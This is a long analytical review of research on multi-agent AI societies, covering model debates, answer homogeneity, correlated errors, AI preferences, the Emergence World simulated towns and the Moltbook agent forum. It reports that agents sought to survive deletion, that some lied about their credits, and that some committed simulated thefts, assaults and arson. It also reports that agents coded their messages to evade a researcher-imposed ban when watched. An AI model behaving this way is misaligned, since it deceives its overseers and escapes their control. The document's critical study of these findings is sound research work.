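The agents debated ten questions, on subjects such as euthanasia, free speech and a universal basic income. The first was how to stop the exploitation of nature and animals, "even if it requires radical changes to human civilisation". One set of debates used mostly proprietary models, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok, and a human expert joined in to provoke them. The other set used open models, which anyone can download and modify, and two of these models acted as provocateurs. Mistral-OpenOrca argued aggressively against putting humans first, and TinyLlama proposed extreme solutions such as government by AI.

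The proprietary models mostly agreed with one another, making 123 more statements of agreement than of disagreement. They often disagreed with the human provocateur but remained polite. A program that grouped comments by meaning found at most five clusters among the proprietary models and more than twelve among the open models, whose comments also shifted further in meaning from one to the next. Some open models often sided with the provocateurs. Several opposed TinyLlama's proposals, but only Qwen notably opposed Mistral-OpenOrca.

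Opinions stayed close together in one set of debates and were more scattered in the other. But the debates compared proprietary models with open ones, not aligned agents with unaligned ones, so they can't show whether agents with different aims converge. Even the comparison between proprietary and open models is uncertain, because one set had a human provocateur and the other had two AI provocateurs. Two agents told to say extreme things will add clusters of opinion by themselves, and so will a weak model that wanders off the subject.

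The debates are also limited because the agents' aims came from prompts. A model that argues for government by AI because it was instructed to may drop the position when its instructions change. The debates can show how readily models adopt or resist an argument, but not whether lasting differences in values would persist after agents interact, since the researchers had not established that the agents had any. The agents also never had to act on what they said or give anything up.

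### The proposal that competing agents check one another

Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues draw a strategy from their study, which they call managed misalignment. People would stop trying to make every AI system share their values. They would instead keep many systems with different, partly overlapping aims, and side with whichever were friendliest at the time. Competition would stop any single system from dominating, much as variety makes an ecosystem resilient. The argument runs:

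1. A generally intelligent system must be able to carry out any computation.
2. No method can predict everything that such a system will do.
3. So nobody can guarantee that it will always act as people wish.
4. But independent systems with different aims are unlikely all to turn harmful at once, and the chance falls exponentially as their number grows.
5. So people should rely on variety instead of control.

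The second step rests on Alan Turing's theorem that no single procedure can tell, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. People can still prove things about particular programs, for example that a program that only counts to ten will stop. Developers might also build particular systems whose behaviour they can keep within limits, even though no method works for all systems. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues also say that the same proof makes it impossible to steer an AI system's behaviour, but their strategy requires people to steer it by strengthening some agents against others.

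The fourth step has the same two problems as the hope that someone would expose a plot. The systems may share a flaw, and a few attackers may be enough to succeed.

A friendly agent can persuade a hostile one only if the hostile one is open to argument. But a population open to argument can also be persuaded by hostile agents, as the open models showed. Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues see the same trade-off in the proprietary models, whose safeguards helped them resist provocation but would also make them harder to correct if they went wrong. Managed misalignment would therefore need friendly agents that resist persuasion and hostile agents that yield to it, and the debates give no indication of how to achieve this.

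### How similar the models' answers are

Competing agents can check one another only if they differ. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) looked for differences in answers to 100 requests that have no single right answer, such as writing a motto or a metaphor. They put each request to each of 25 models 50 times and turned every answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The similarity of two answers is close to 1 if they mean nearly the same thing and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

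Answers from the same model had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79 per cent of cases. Average similarity between different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3, from a Chinese company, and OpenAI's GPT-4o had an average similarity of 0.81, and they used several identical phrases when describing a phone case. When asked for a metaphor about time, most models compared it to a river.

These numbers are hard to interpret without knowing how similar the answers would be if the models had different ideas. Jiang and colleagues compared them with pairs of answers to unrelated requests, which scored between 0.1 and 0.2, though they warn that this shows only the scale. Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) made a more demanding comparison in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*. They took answers that Jiang's team had shared with them and paired ones that expressed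 different ideas in response to the same request, such as time as a river and time as a thief. Even these pairs typically scored 0.70 to 0.72, because both answers covered the same subject in the same style.

Between 20 and 32 per cent of the pairs with different ideas scored above 0.8. In Jiang and colleagues' test the figure was 61 per cent, even with a sampling method intended to increase variety. Some uniformity therefore remains after allowing for the criticism, but less than the first comparison suggested. Schaeffer and colleagues also rejected the claim that answers about time fall into two main groups, rivers and weavers. In the answers they obtained from Jiang's team, 90 per cent mentioned a river, only 3 per cent mentioned weaving, and the rest used many rarer images.

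Neither team had a set of human answers to compare with. People have called time a river since antiquity, so the models may only be repeating a human habit. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers online but suspected that language models had written most of them. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports that Wenger and Kenett (2025) compared models with people on creative tasks and found that models' answers resembled each other much more than people's answers did.

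Some of the sameness also depends on how people phrase the request. Schaeffer and colleagues told models to write as a poet known for startling images, or to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The most common idea then appeared in about 35 per cent of the answers they could classify, down from 48 per cent, but the number of different ideas did not clearly rise. Metaphors also reveal little about values, since two systems could both compare time to a river and still have opposite goals.

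### Shared mistakes

Mistakes matter more for oversight, because a second system is useful as a checker only if it catches what the first one misses. Kim and colleagues studied how 349 models answered 12,032 multiple-choice questions and how another set of 71 models answered 14,042 questions. When both models in a pair got a question wrong, they counted how often the two had chosen the same wrong answer.

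| Set of models | Same wrong answer | Expected if models picked wrong answers at random |
|---|---|---|
| 349 models | 42% | 13% |
| 71 models | 60% | 33% |

Models from the same company shared more mistakes, and so did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies and had different designs. Picking the best model from each of five companies may therefore give less variety than picking five less accurate ones.

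Random guessing is a low standard, though, because examiners write wrong answers to be tempting, and people who fail a question often choose the same one too. The link with accuracy may also come from errors in the answer key, since good models will agree on right answers that the key marks as wrong. These results give good reason to doubt that the models fail independently, but they don't prove that the models share deep flaws.

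Kim and colleagues also showed the effect of such similarity in a simulated job market, where up to 20 firms each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. If the rankings were independent, the chance that all 20 firms would turn down a given applicant would be 0.75^20, or about 0.3 per cent. In the simulation, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interviews. Some of them may have been unsuitable for the job, in which case the models were right to agree. Still, the 20 firms gave applicants far fewer than 20 independent chances, and 20 AI overseers might likewise provide far fewer than 20 independent checks on a dangerous plan.

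### Whether models have preferences

Similar mistakes don't imply similar values, and systems can have diverse values only if they prefer some things to others. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether models have preferences by making 23 of them choose between pairs of outcomes. The 500 outcomes ranged from receiving a pet parrot to AI systems gaining the legal right to own property. They presented each pair in both orders so that a habit of picking the first option would cancel out.

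They then tried to fit the choices to a scale of value. In their model, each outcome x has an average value μ(x) and a spread σ(x), which allows for wavering. The chance of choosing x over y is

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))),

where Φ gives the area under the bell curve to the left of a number. If x is worth one unit more than y and both spreads are 1, the model should choose x about 76 per cent of the time. The better this formula predicts a model's choices, the more coherent its preferences are.

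Larger models were more decisive and consistent. One sign of inconsistency is a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. Random choices would produce cycles in a quarter of all triples, but the largest models produced them in less than 1 per cent. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that these models have value systems in a meaningful sense. They also describe alarming cases, including models that valued AI systems above humans.

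The evidence consists of answers to hypothetical questions, and a model that consistently prefers an outcome in its answers may do nothing to bring it about. But the result weakens the idea that models merely repeat whatever the last prompt suggested. It doesn't show that AI systems hold diverse values, because two models with consistent preferences can have the same preferences or opposite ones.

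Developers can also change these preferences. Mazeika and colleagues retrained one model to match the choices of a citizens' assembly. This reduced the model's political bias, and the change carried over to new situations. If every company trained its models to match the same assembly's choices, the AI society might be united and friendly to people, but any mistake in those choices would affect every system.

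## Emergence World: simulated towns run by one model or several

*Emergence World* (Akkil, Kokku and colleagues, 2026), by researchers at the New York company Emergence AI, describes five simulated towns where agents lived for 15 days with memories, money, laws and the means to hurt each other. Each of four towns ran on a single model. The fifth mixed agents running on models from four companies, which offers a rare chance to see whether different AI systems stay different when they share a society.

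### How the towns worked

Every town had ten agents with the same names and roles, including a risk researcher called Kade, a resource strategist called Flora and a community anchor called Lovely. They could visit more than 40 places and use over 120 tools, which were commands for actions such as moving, talking, writing and voting. Many tools worked only in certain places. For example, an agent had to go to the town hall to vote. The software kept a log of events, a diary and a record of relationships for each agent, and supplied live news and New York's actual weather.

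Each agent's energy ran down constantly, and the agent died if it reached zero. Recharging cost credits, and each agent started with three. An agent could earn more by pitching its achievements to the others, who voted on grants. It could also ask for a gift, or steal. A theft took everything the victim had, up to ten credits. The researchers also counted two other crimes, punching another agent and setting fire to a building. The rules banned all three crimes, but the agents had tools that still let them commit them.

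Any agent could propose a law, a new tool, a new resident or the removal of a current resident. A proposal passed if 70 per cent of the agents supported it. The proposer counted as a supporter, so in a full town a proposal needed six more votes.

| Town | Survivors out of 10 | Recorded crimes | Voting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 10 | 0 | 58 proposals, 98% of votes in favour |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 10 | 683 | 26 proposals, 55–85% of votes in favour |
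| Mixed | 3 | 237 | more voting than in any other town, about 55% of votes in favour |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 0 | 183 | a few proposals, most votes in favour |
| GPT-5-mini | 0 | 2 | 2 proposals, no votes |

The numbers of survivors, the approval rates, and the crime totals for the Claude and mixed towns come from Akkil and colleagues' paper. The other crime totals come from *Emergence World*, a post on Emergence AI's website. The numbers of proposals in the Gemini and GPT-5-mini towns come from HotNews.ro's *Un experiment a pus cele mai cunoscute modele AI să conducă o lume*, which relays a report by the technology site Gizmodo.

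The crime counts are only a rough guide. The company's post lists 352 crimes in the mixed town, but the paper's breakdown by agent adds up to 237, with no explanation for the difference in either source. The breakdown also lists 28 fires for Flora, but the paper gives the number as 56 elsewhere.

In the Grok town, an agent threw the first punch within hours. Five of the ten agents had broken the rules by the end of the first day, and all ten were dead within four days. The GPT-5-mini agents committed almost no crimes but did too little to keep themselves alive, and all died within a week. The Gemini agents all survived, but they were still committing crimes at a steady rate when the run ended.

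### What changed in mixed company

The mixed town had three Gemini agents, three Grok agents, two Claude agents and two GPT-5-mini agents. Akkil and colleagues compared how often each model's agents broke the rules in this town and in a town where every agent ran on that model.

| Model | Share of actions that broke the rules, alone | In the mixed town |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 5.3% | 4.2% |
| Grok | 4.6% | 0.4% |
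| GPT-5-mini | 0.4% | 0.5% |
| Claude | 0% | 0.04% |

The paper calls this normative drift, meaning that an agent's conduct depends partly on the norms of the population around it. If this is right, even testing a model among copies of itself can't establish that it is safe.

The change in the Claude agents, which has attracted the most attention, consists of three acts by one agent, Kade. Flora, which ran on Gemini, had been burning buildings since early in the run, and by day 10 it had set fire to Kade's home twice and to the library twice. Kade then threatened Flora once and stole from it twice. Kade did nothing else of the kind in 4,122 actions, and Lovely, the other Claude agent, broke no rules. The researchers set out to count three kinds of crime, and threats are not among them, so by their definition the Claude agents committed two crimes.

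Emergence AI suggests that a safe agent can "learn" unsafe norms from its peers. Retaliation is a simpler explanation, because Kade stole only from the agent that had burned down Kade's home. Nobody burned down a home in the Claude town, so we don't know how Claude agents there would have reacted. Kade may have had the same dispositions in both towns but been provoked in only one.

There were also too few episodes to establish that mixed company made a difference, and chance alone could explain the contrast between the towns. Kade took 1,826 actions in the Claude town. If the other nine agents there were about as active, the agents in that town took roughly 18,000 actions in total. The two Claude agents in the mixed town had one such episode in 8,168 actions. At that rate, the Claude town would be expected to have about two episodes, and the chance of none would be about 11 per cent.

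The fall in the Grok agents' rate is much larger and harder to dismiss. Akkil and colleagues think that law-abiding neighbours restrained them. However, the Grok town's average covers all ten roles, while in the mixed town Grok played only the scientist, the architect and the intelligence specialist. The conflict mediator, Anchor, had instructions to use "physical confrontations" and took part in the Grok town's first fight. Gemini played this role in the mixed town. Many of the Grok town's crimes were also part of chains in which one agent hit another and the victim hit back. Neighbours that didn't hit back would shorten these chains, and so could lower the Grok agents' rate even if the Grok agents didn't adopt their norms.

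Akkil and colleagues argue that rule-breaking depends on the model rather than the role, since Kade broke the rules in 3.6 per cent of its actions in the Grok town. But the three Gemini agents in the mixed town differed widely. Flora broke the rules in 7.8 per cent of its actions, Mira (the behaviour analyst) in 3.1 per cent and Anchor in 0.6 per cent. The model clearly matters, but so does something else, which could be the role or what happened to each agent.

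The agents converged little, which is the more useful result for the argument from diversity. After living together for up to 15 days, the Gemini agents were still by far the worst offenders and the Claude agents still committed hardly any offences. The researchers also checked suspicious statements against the town's records and confirmed 12 deceptions in the mixed town, ten by Gemini agents and none by Claude agents. Votes were split almost evenly. Differences in conduct can therefore survive interaction, at least for two weeks and among models from different companies. It is less certain that they reflect different values, because a model may behave differently merely because it is worse at following rules or keeping track of its situation.

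### Whether the mixture protected anyone

The lasting differences among the mixed town's residents did little to help them. Flora and Mira committed 216 of the town's 237 crimes, and the other eight agents failed to stop them. Flora burned three buildings on day 4 and twelve on day 12.

The residents could have voted to remove an offender, but removal needed 70 per cent support, and barely half of the votes on all proposals in the town were in favour. Disagreement is supposed to prevent a hostile consensus, but it may also have prevented the other residents from agreeing on a defence. Emergence AI reports that Mira eventually cast the deciding vote for its own removal. This apparently happened in the mixed town, since the other towns lost nobody, held no votes or ended within days. If so, the majority that wanted to remove Mira, an offender, could not reach 70 per cent without Mira's own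 vote.

Crime in the mixed town levelled off late in the run. Deaths are a more likely reason than restraint within the population, which Akkil and colleagues mention as a possibility. Only three agents survived, and two of them were Kade and Lovely, so at least one of the two main offenders must have died.

The mixed town's results also don't clearly show that variety made it safer. The company's post suggests that mixing models may partly prevent runaway violence, because the results fell between the extremes, but they would have done so even if mixing had no effect. If each agent had fared as the average agent did in its own model's town, five agents would have survived (two Claude and three Gemini), and there would have been about 260 crimes. In fact, three agents survived, and there were 352 crimes by the company's count or 237 by the paper's.

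### A peaceful town of copies

The peaceful town had the least disagreement. All ten of its agents ran on the same Claude weights, and 98 per cent of their 332 votes were in favour, although every prompt included an instruction not to "simply vote 'for' everything". Emergence AI itself calls this a rubber-stamp dynamic. The agents passed twelve measures on the first day, including a tax on inaction and a rule that public claims must be testable, and by the end they had added 32 articles to the constitution. Agents could choose from 20 labels to describe their relationships, such as rival or best friend. Those in the Claude town used only five, while those in the mixed town used twelve, and seven of the mixed town's ten residents were lost. These results are the opposite of what one would expect if variety of outlook produced peace.

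The 98 per cent figure may exaggerate the agreement a little. Proposals passed automatically on the sixth supporting vote, and the town averaged fewer than six votes per proposal, so several agents often had no chance to object. Even so, there can't have been much opposition. If one of the nine possible voters had opposed everything and the agents had voted in random order, that agent would have voted before the proposal passed two times out of three, and approval would have fallen to about 90 per cent.

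The choice of model mattered more than uniformity. The Grok and GPT-5-mini towns were also populations of copies, and all their residents died, so the results don't show that uniformity causes peace. The argument from consensus allows for either outcome, because if one resident in a town of copies had a harmful disposition, all ten probably would.

Agents in the peaceful town also lied. Akkil and colleagues confirmed 18 cases in which a Claude agent lied about its credits, more than in any other town. Typically, an agent said that it had no credits left, would shut down and needed a gift, when the records showed that it still had some. Another 11 statements were part of experiments in which agents had openly planned to spread false claims and see who believed them. Angelo (2026) reported the study for *Fortune* in *Researchers let AI models run a simulated society. Claude was the safest*,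 a headline that is right about punches, thefts and fires but does not reflect the lies about credits.

The deception counts are a weak basis for comparing the towns, though the lies themselves are well documented. A lie sent to five neighbours counted as five, and the Grok agents had four confirmed deceptions in four days, nearly as many per day as the Claude agents. The researchers used a Gemini model to pick out suspicious statements, and they warn that it may have missed some. An overseer who counted only crimes would have found none in the Claude town and missed the lies.

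### Prompts that invited trouble

The prompts gave all the agents reasons to misbehave. Each agent had to maintain its "influence", and one way to do this was to assert "social dominance through physical interactions", including punches, though the same passage described violence as criminal. The conflict mediator's role description began with "You manufacture productive conflict", and the intelligence specialist's included the advice "Take what you can". The arson tool's description classed arson as an extreme crime and limited the tool to cases where "your character is driven to destruction, revenge, or chaos". Akkil and colleagues included the criminal tools to create moral dilemmas.

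A model might well treat all this as an invitation to write a lively story. The number of fires is therefore a poor guide to what the same model would do with access to a company's computers. But agents in every town had the same prompts, so the prompts alone cannot explain why one town had hundreds of crimes and another had none. The models at least differ in how they respond to an invitation to behave badly.

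The study was also small. The researchers ran each kind of town several times but published figures from only one representative run of each. They report that the general pattern was the same every time, and they make no statistical claims. They tested one mixture of models with one assignment of roles, in which Claude had the gentlest role, community anchor. Rerunning the mixed town with the roles swapped would help separate the effect of the model from that of the role. The researchers also used cheaper models rather than each company's best.

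No humans lived in the towns, which is the study's most serious limitation for the question of hostility to humans. Emergence AI does report that Mira began to treat the human operators as experimental subjects, testing whether posts on the town billboard could change their beliefs. Otherwise the study measured only how agents treated one another. This may not predict how they would treat people, because agents that burn each other's houses could be harmless to people, while peaceful agents could still agree on something that harms them.

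### A false report that humans would end their world

The company's second study gave the agents a reason to turn against humans. *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment* (Barkley, 2026), a Bloomberg article from September, reports that the researchers built seven identical towns, each run by different models, and observed them for 16 days. The researchers then staged shocks such as phishing attacks and misinformation campaigns. According to the Bulgarian news site Actualno, one was a false claim that human lawmakers were preparing to shut down the agents' world.

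In theory, this is a good test of instrumental convergence, because all the agents in a town learned at once that humans might switch the town off. If a common threat can unite an AI society against people, some sign of that should appear.

Barkley writes that agents who believed the experiment might end explored ways to survive deletion. In another scenario, agents accepted false information from other agents without checking it and voted to "kill" a fellow agent. Neither Barkley nor Actualno reports that agents blamed humans for the planned shutdown or proposed to act against them. They also don't say how many agents looked for ways to survive or how the researchers recognised such attempts.

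These gaps matter because an agent can resist deletion without being hostile, for example by asking the lawmakers to change their minds rather than trying to deceive them. It also matters whether agents carried out a plan or only considered it, and whether one agent did so or most of a town. The published accounts support the claim that some agents respond to a threat of deletion by looking for a way to avoid it, but they don't show how many would oppose humans.

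Another incident in the same study comes closer to a hostile consensus. Actualno reports that agents in the Claude town found that the quickest way to develop their economy was to contact parties outside the simulation, which the researchers had explicitly forbidden. The agents stopped using the word "contact", put their messages into code and carried on. Satya Nitta, the company's chief executive, said the agents seemed to behave well once they realised someone was watching, but secretly kept exchanging coded messages.

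If that account is accurate, the agents colluded to get around a rule that people had set for them. They could have done so without ill will, simply because the rule obstructed their goal. A town of copies also meets several of Drexler's conditions for easy collusion. Their collusion would be another reason not to rely on the earlier Claude town's clean record.

The evidence for concealment elsewhere in the study is less convincing. Every town developed its own way of speaking that the researchers found hard to follow. Agents running on GPT-5.5 dropped grammar and shortened their messages, while those running on Gemini 3.5 Flash became wordy and full of jargon. Nitta sees clear evidence that agents were trying to be less transparent, though he says he doesn't know why they communicate this way. Both habits can have innocent causes. Agents would have good reason to be brief under a rule like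 the one in the first study, where the prompt warned that empty talk would drain their energy faster. Jargon can build up when agents keep reading and imitating each other's messages.

In the second study, the Grok town again ended on the fourth day, this time because the agents failed to cooperate and ran out of energy. This suggests that some differences between models persist when the experiment is repeated. But neither press account mentions a mixed town, so the second study adds no evidence on whether living with other models changes an agent's behaviour.

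### The company's interest in the results

Emergence AI, which builds AI systems for other businesses, ends its post on the first study by arguing that "formally verified safety architectures" must become a basic part of autonomous AI. Formal verification means proving mathematically that a program cannot do certain things. The trade publication Verdict also reports the company's call for stronger guardrails of this kind in an interview with Nitta.

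Verified guardrails may be a good remedy. If software refuses every command to burn a building, no agent can burn one, however its neighbours behave. But the researchers did not compare towns with and without such guardrails, so the results don't show how much they would help. The company also has a commercial reason to stress alarming behaviour and to present it as something that training alone cannot prevent. Nitta's interpretations therefore warrant caution, particularly his descriptions of what agents were trying to hide. The commercial motive matters less for the first study's counts, because the researchers released their prompts and logs, which others can check.

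### The AI Village

The Indian science magazine Shaastra discusses Emergence World alongside the AI Village, a project in which agents from several makers work together and deal with people on real tasks, such as raising money for charity. An agent in the Village can waste a person's time, mislead a donor or do something useful, and the person can complain, refuse or help. The Village is therefore a better place than a simulated town to observe how a mixed group of agents treats humans.

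The Village makes it harder to find out why agents behave as they do. Its agents face uncontrolled outside events, and no second village runs a single model under the same conditions. If an agent there misled someone, an observer could not tell whether it had learned this from the other agents or would have done the same alone. A mixed town with human residents, run many times alongside matching towns of copies of one model, would combine the advantages of the Village and Emergence World.

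## Moltbook: who wrote the anti-human manifestos

Emergence World could not test whether agents would turn against humans living among them, because it had no human inhabitants. Moltbook, an online forum for AI agents, opened on 28 January 2026. Within two days, it contained posts declaring humanity obsolete, though no researcher had staged anything to provoke them. If agents wrote these posts unprompted, an AI society may have begun to move towards a hostile consensus, but people may have written the posts themselves or told agents to write them.

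### A forum for agents

Matt Schlicht, who runs the company Octane AI, modelled Moltbook on Reddit. Agents post, comment and vote in themed communities, and people can only watch. The agents run on OpenClaw, a free program that connects a language model such as Claude, GPT or Gemini to its owner's computer and accounts. The owner, who can describe the agent's personality in a file, sends the agent a sign-up link, and the agent can then visit the site by itself. Mediafax's *Moltbook* reports that Schlicht left most of the running of the site to his own bot, Clawd Clawderberg.

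*The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that more than 150,000 agents registered within 72 hours, and the site soon claimed 1.5 million. These totals are a poor guide to how many agents used the site. Security researcher Gal Nagli said he had registered 500,000 accounts with a single agent (Afisha Daily, *Появилась соцсеть для ИИ-агентов*). *The Anatomy of the Moltbook Social Graph* (Holtz, 2026) found only 6,159 agents that had posted or commented in the first three and a half days.

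Agents on Moltbook discussed their own consciousness, founded a lobster religion called Crustafarianism and appeared to be inventing a private language. Elon Musk saw "the very early stages of the singularity". TechRadar's *Everything you need to know about Moltbook, the 'Reddit for OpenClaw agents'* reports that Andrej Karpathy, a former OpenAI researcher, was also impressed but soon called the site "a dumpster fire". The computer scientist Simon Willison thought the agents were replaying science fiction from their training data. Harlan Stewart of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute found that several of the most popular screenshots were linked to human marketing accounts or showed posts that did not exist on the site.

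Moltbook had also left its database open to the public. Anyone could copy an agent's key, which works like a password, and post under the agent's name. The site went offline on 31 January and came back on 3 February with new keys for every agent.

Meta confirmed on 10 March that it had bought Moltbook. Most of the early agents were inactive by then. Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues (2026), in *Form Without Function*, followed the site until 9 March and found that 92.7 per cent of agents with at least five posts or comments had stopped. The forum probably continued after the sale, since Moltbook claimed about 2 million posts when Meta bought it, and De Marzo, Marin and Garcia (2026) analyse more than 4 million in *Collective Behavior of AI Agents*, revised in October.

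### Four ways to produce a manifesto

An anti-human post under an agent's name could have come about in several ways:

- A person typed it, using a stolen key.
- A person told the agent to write it.
- A person gave the agent the personality of a machine rebel and left it to post unattended.
- The agent wrote it without any such instruction, drawing on its training and on other posts.

Only in the last case could the post express the agent's own view, and even then the agent might be imitating a story. Li's method uses the timing of posts, so at best it can separate the first two cases from the last two. It can't distinguish an agent with a rebel personality running on a schedule from an agent with views of its own.

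### Telling a schedule from a person

OpenClaw wakes each agent at regular intervals, which its developers call a heartbeat. Moltbook's instructions originally told agents to wait at least four hours between visits. On each visit the agent reads some posts, decides whether to write anything and goes dormant again. A person can prompt it at any time. Li therefore expected unattended agents to post at regular intervals and measured regularity with the coefficient of variation:

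CoV = (standard deviation of the gaps between posts) / (mean gap).

Here are two invented agents that each post five times in 16 hours.

| | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Times of posts | 00:00, 04:00, 08:30, 12:00, 16:00 | 09:00, 09:30, 10:00, 00:00, 01:00 |
| Gaps in hours | 4, 4.5, 3.5, 4 | 0.5, 0.5, 14, 1 |
| Mean gap | 4 | 4 |
| Standard deviation | 0.35 | 5.78 |
| CoV | 0.09 | 1.44 |

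For agent B, the gaps differ from the mean by −3.5, −3.5, 10 and −3 hours. The squares of these differences average 33.4, and the square root of that is 5.78. Li classes agents with a CoV below 0.5 as autonomous, those above 1 as human-influenced, and those in between as mixed. A therefore counts as autonomous and B as human-influenced.

Li collected 226,938 posts and 447,043 comments by 55,932 agents over 14 days. The method requires at least five posts per agent, and only 9,838 agents had that many. Li classified 15.3 per cent of these as autonomous, 54.8 per cent as human-influenced and 29.9 per cent as mixed. The autonomous group therefore contains about 1,500 agents, less than 3 per cent of the total.

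Li then searched for the first post on each of six subjects that had attracted attention and compared how common each subject was before and after the shutdown.

| Subject | Timing of first author | Fall in share of content after the shutdown | Li's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consciousness | irregular | 2.5-fold | probably human |
| Crustafarianism | irregular | 2.9-fold | probably human |
| Cryptocurrency | irregular | 2.5-fold | probably human |
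| Hostility to humans | mixed | 7.2-fold | probably human |
| "My human" | unclassified | 3.9-fold | suggested by the site |
| Secret languages | unclassified | 1.6-fold | unclear |

None of the six began with an agent that the method classes as autonomous. Li concludes that people probably staged the manifestos through AI agents.

### Unattended agents that look human

Irregular timing is weak evidence of a human author, because unattended agents can easily post at irregular times too.

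| What the unattended agent does | CoV | Li's class |
|---|---|---|
| Posts every 4 hours | 0 | autonomous |
| Visits every 4 hours and posts at random on a quarter of its visits | 0.87 | mixed |
| Posts every 4 hours for two days, then every half hour for one day | 1.17 | human-influenced |
| Posts every 4 hours, with 20 normal gaps and one of 44 hours | 1.44 | human-influenced |

In the second example, the agent sometimes has nothing to post. If it posts at random on a share p of its visits, its CoV is √(1 − p), so the method classes it as autonomous only if it posts on more than three-quarters of its visits. The first author of anti-human content had a CoV of 0.881. An unattended agent would have the same CoV if it posted on about 22 per cent of its visits, but an agent that a person prompted now and then could have it too.

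The third example reflects a real change in Moltbook's instructions. Zerhoudi and colleagues compared archived copies and found that on 5 February, in the middle of Li's 14 days, the site changed the interval between visits from four hours to 30 minutes. They also examined the 100 most active agents that were still posting near the end of their study. The timing of 99 of them was irregular, yet many of these acted less than a minute after their previous action, which suggests automation. This isn't an exact test of Li's method, because Zerhoudi and colleagues counted both comments and posts, while Li used only posts.

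The fourth example matters most, because Li relies on the shutdown to validate the method. Every agent needed a new key afterwards, and Li expected those with attentive owners to return first. Of the agents that posted in the first six hours, 87.7 per cent had irregular timing, compared with 36.9 per cent overall. But any agent active both before and after the shutdown has a very long gap in its record. Li describes removing gaps of less than a second but doesn't mention removing this one. If it stayed in, returning agents would look irregular regardless of who wrote their posts, and the shutdown itself would partly produce the result Li uses to validate the method.

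Li's account of the shutdown is also inconsistent. Li writes that the shutdown lasted 44 hours, but gives start and end times almost 68 hours apart. Li also writes in one passage that human-operated agents came back first, and in another that agents running on a schedule did.

Li compared timing with two other possible signals of human involvement. One covered promotional language, signs that an agent was completing a task, and exaggerated talk of being an AI. The other was the profiles of the agents' owners. Both had almost no association with timing, scoring 0.04 on a scale where 0 means no association and 1 a perfect one. Li suggests that each signal captures a different kind of human involvement. That may be so, but the result would be the same if timing had little to do with human involvement.

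Li's data may also be badly incomplete. *MoltNet* (Feng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) merged ten collections covering 148,000 agents and counted 356,389 posts about a single cryptocurrency scheme on 9 February alone, more than Li collected for the whole fortnight. If that count is right, Li's percentages don't describe the whole forum.

Li's verdict on the manifestos is based mainly on their decline after the shutdown, from 0.43 to 0.06 per cent of posts. A few people losing interest could have caused this, but so could a passing fashion among agents. Talk of "my human" also fell almost fourfold, which Li attributes to a disruption in the site's automatic suggestions. Advertising increased after the shutdown, which would have reduced the share of other subjects. The search terms were also loose. One was "humans are", which would also match a remark that humans are asleep.

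The open database and Stewart's findings make human involvement plausible, and Li gives good reason not to treat the manifestos as spontaneous. But the evidence doesn't establish who wrote them. Li acknowledges having no set of posts with known authorship, which a proper test would need. An experimenter could run a few hundred agents, prompt half of them by hand and see whether Li's method identifies those agents.

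### Whether other agents joined in

A human could start a hostile consensus among agents if enough of them took up the idea. So how agents responded to the manifestos matters at least as much as who wrote them.

The response appears to have been small. Even before the shutdown, fewer than one post in 200 matched Li's anti-human search terms, and 97 per cent of the matches were new posts rather than replies. One group of 118 identical posts contained the words "Karma for Karma - AI Agents United - No more humans". Karma is the forum's popularity score, so whoever sent these may have mainly wanted votes. But keyword counts can miss hostility expressed in other words. Zerhoudi and colleagues cite a study by Riegler and Gautam that found widespread anti-human sentiment in 19,802 posts.

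Political propaganda gives a better idea of how a committed minority fares on the forum, because its writers drew some imitators but did not win over the other agents as a whole. Jose, Nair and Greenstadt (2026), in *Large-Scale Analysis of Persuasive Content on Moltbook*, used a language model to label 673,127 posts and checked a sample against two experts' labels. About 1 per cent of the posts were political propaganda, written by 1.5 per cent of agents, and ten agents wrote almost a quarter of them. Of the comments under these posts, 6.6 per cent were also political propaganda, compared with 2.1 per cent under ordinary posts, but 69 per cent were neither political nor propaganda.

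That is only mildly reassuring, because the agents hardly responded to one another. Holtz found that 93.5 per cent of comments received no reply and that 34.1 per cent of messages were exact copies of others. In Zerhoudi and colleagues' larger collection, 91.4 per cent of agents that posted never commented under their own posts. When one agent commented on another's post, the other reciprocated about 3 per cent of the time, against 22 to 60 per cent on human platforms. Agents that barely converse can't argue one another into a hostile consensus or out of hostility. In the naming game described earlier, agents had to respond to one another, and they did converge.

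De Marzo and colleagues find that activity and popularity on Moltbook follow many of the statistical patterns found in human communities. These patterns don't show that agents influence each other's opinions, because, as Holtz points out, similar ones arise in many networks that aren't social.

### Complaints and quarrels

The agents did object to some behaviour. The cryptocurrency scheme filled communities with lines of code, and Feng and colleagues found 886 posts discussing it in communities devoted to other subjects. Of these, 305 were complaints, including some from communities that the scheme had not reached. They see this as agents enforcing shared norms, but enforcement has to penalise the offender, and the complaints didn't. Zerhoudi and colleagues found no enforcement. The ten accounts with the most toxic, manipulative or malicious content received 80,291 upvotes and only 218 downvotes.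 Cryptocurrency posts in the main community fell by 83 per cent in mid-February, after the site's instructions banned them there.

Agents rarely attacked one another, and the attacks were concentrated in certain threads. Feng and colleagues used a language model to label comments that attacked another agent. These made up 3.6 per cent of comments under peaceful posts and 13.7 per cent under hostile ones. They made up 25.9 per cent of later comments when the first comment was hostile, compared with 11.1 per cent when it was not. Hostility may have spread from one agent to the next, or some topics may have provoked attacks regardless of the first comment.

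Most hostile comments received no reply, and the replies they did receive were mostly neutral. Feng and colleagues conclude that agents withdraw from quarrels instead of escalating them. But most friendly comments received no reply either, so the lack of replies is poor evidence of restraint. To show withdrawal, the researchers would have to find that hostile comments get fewer replies than friendly ones in similar places.

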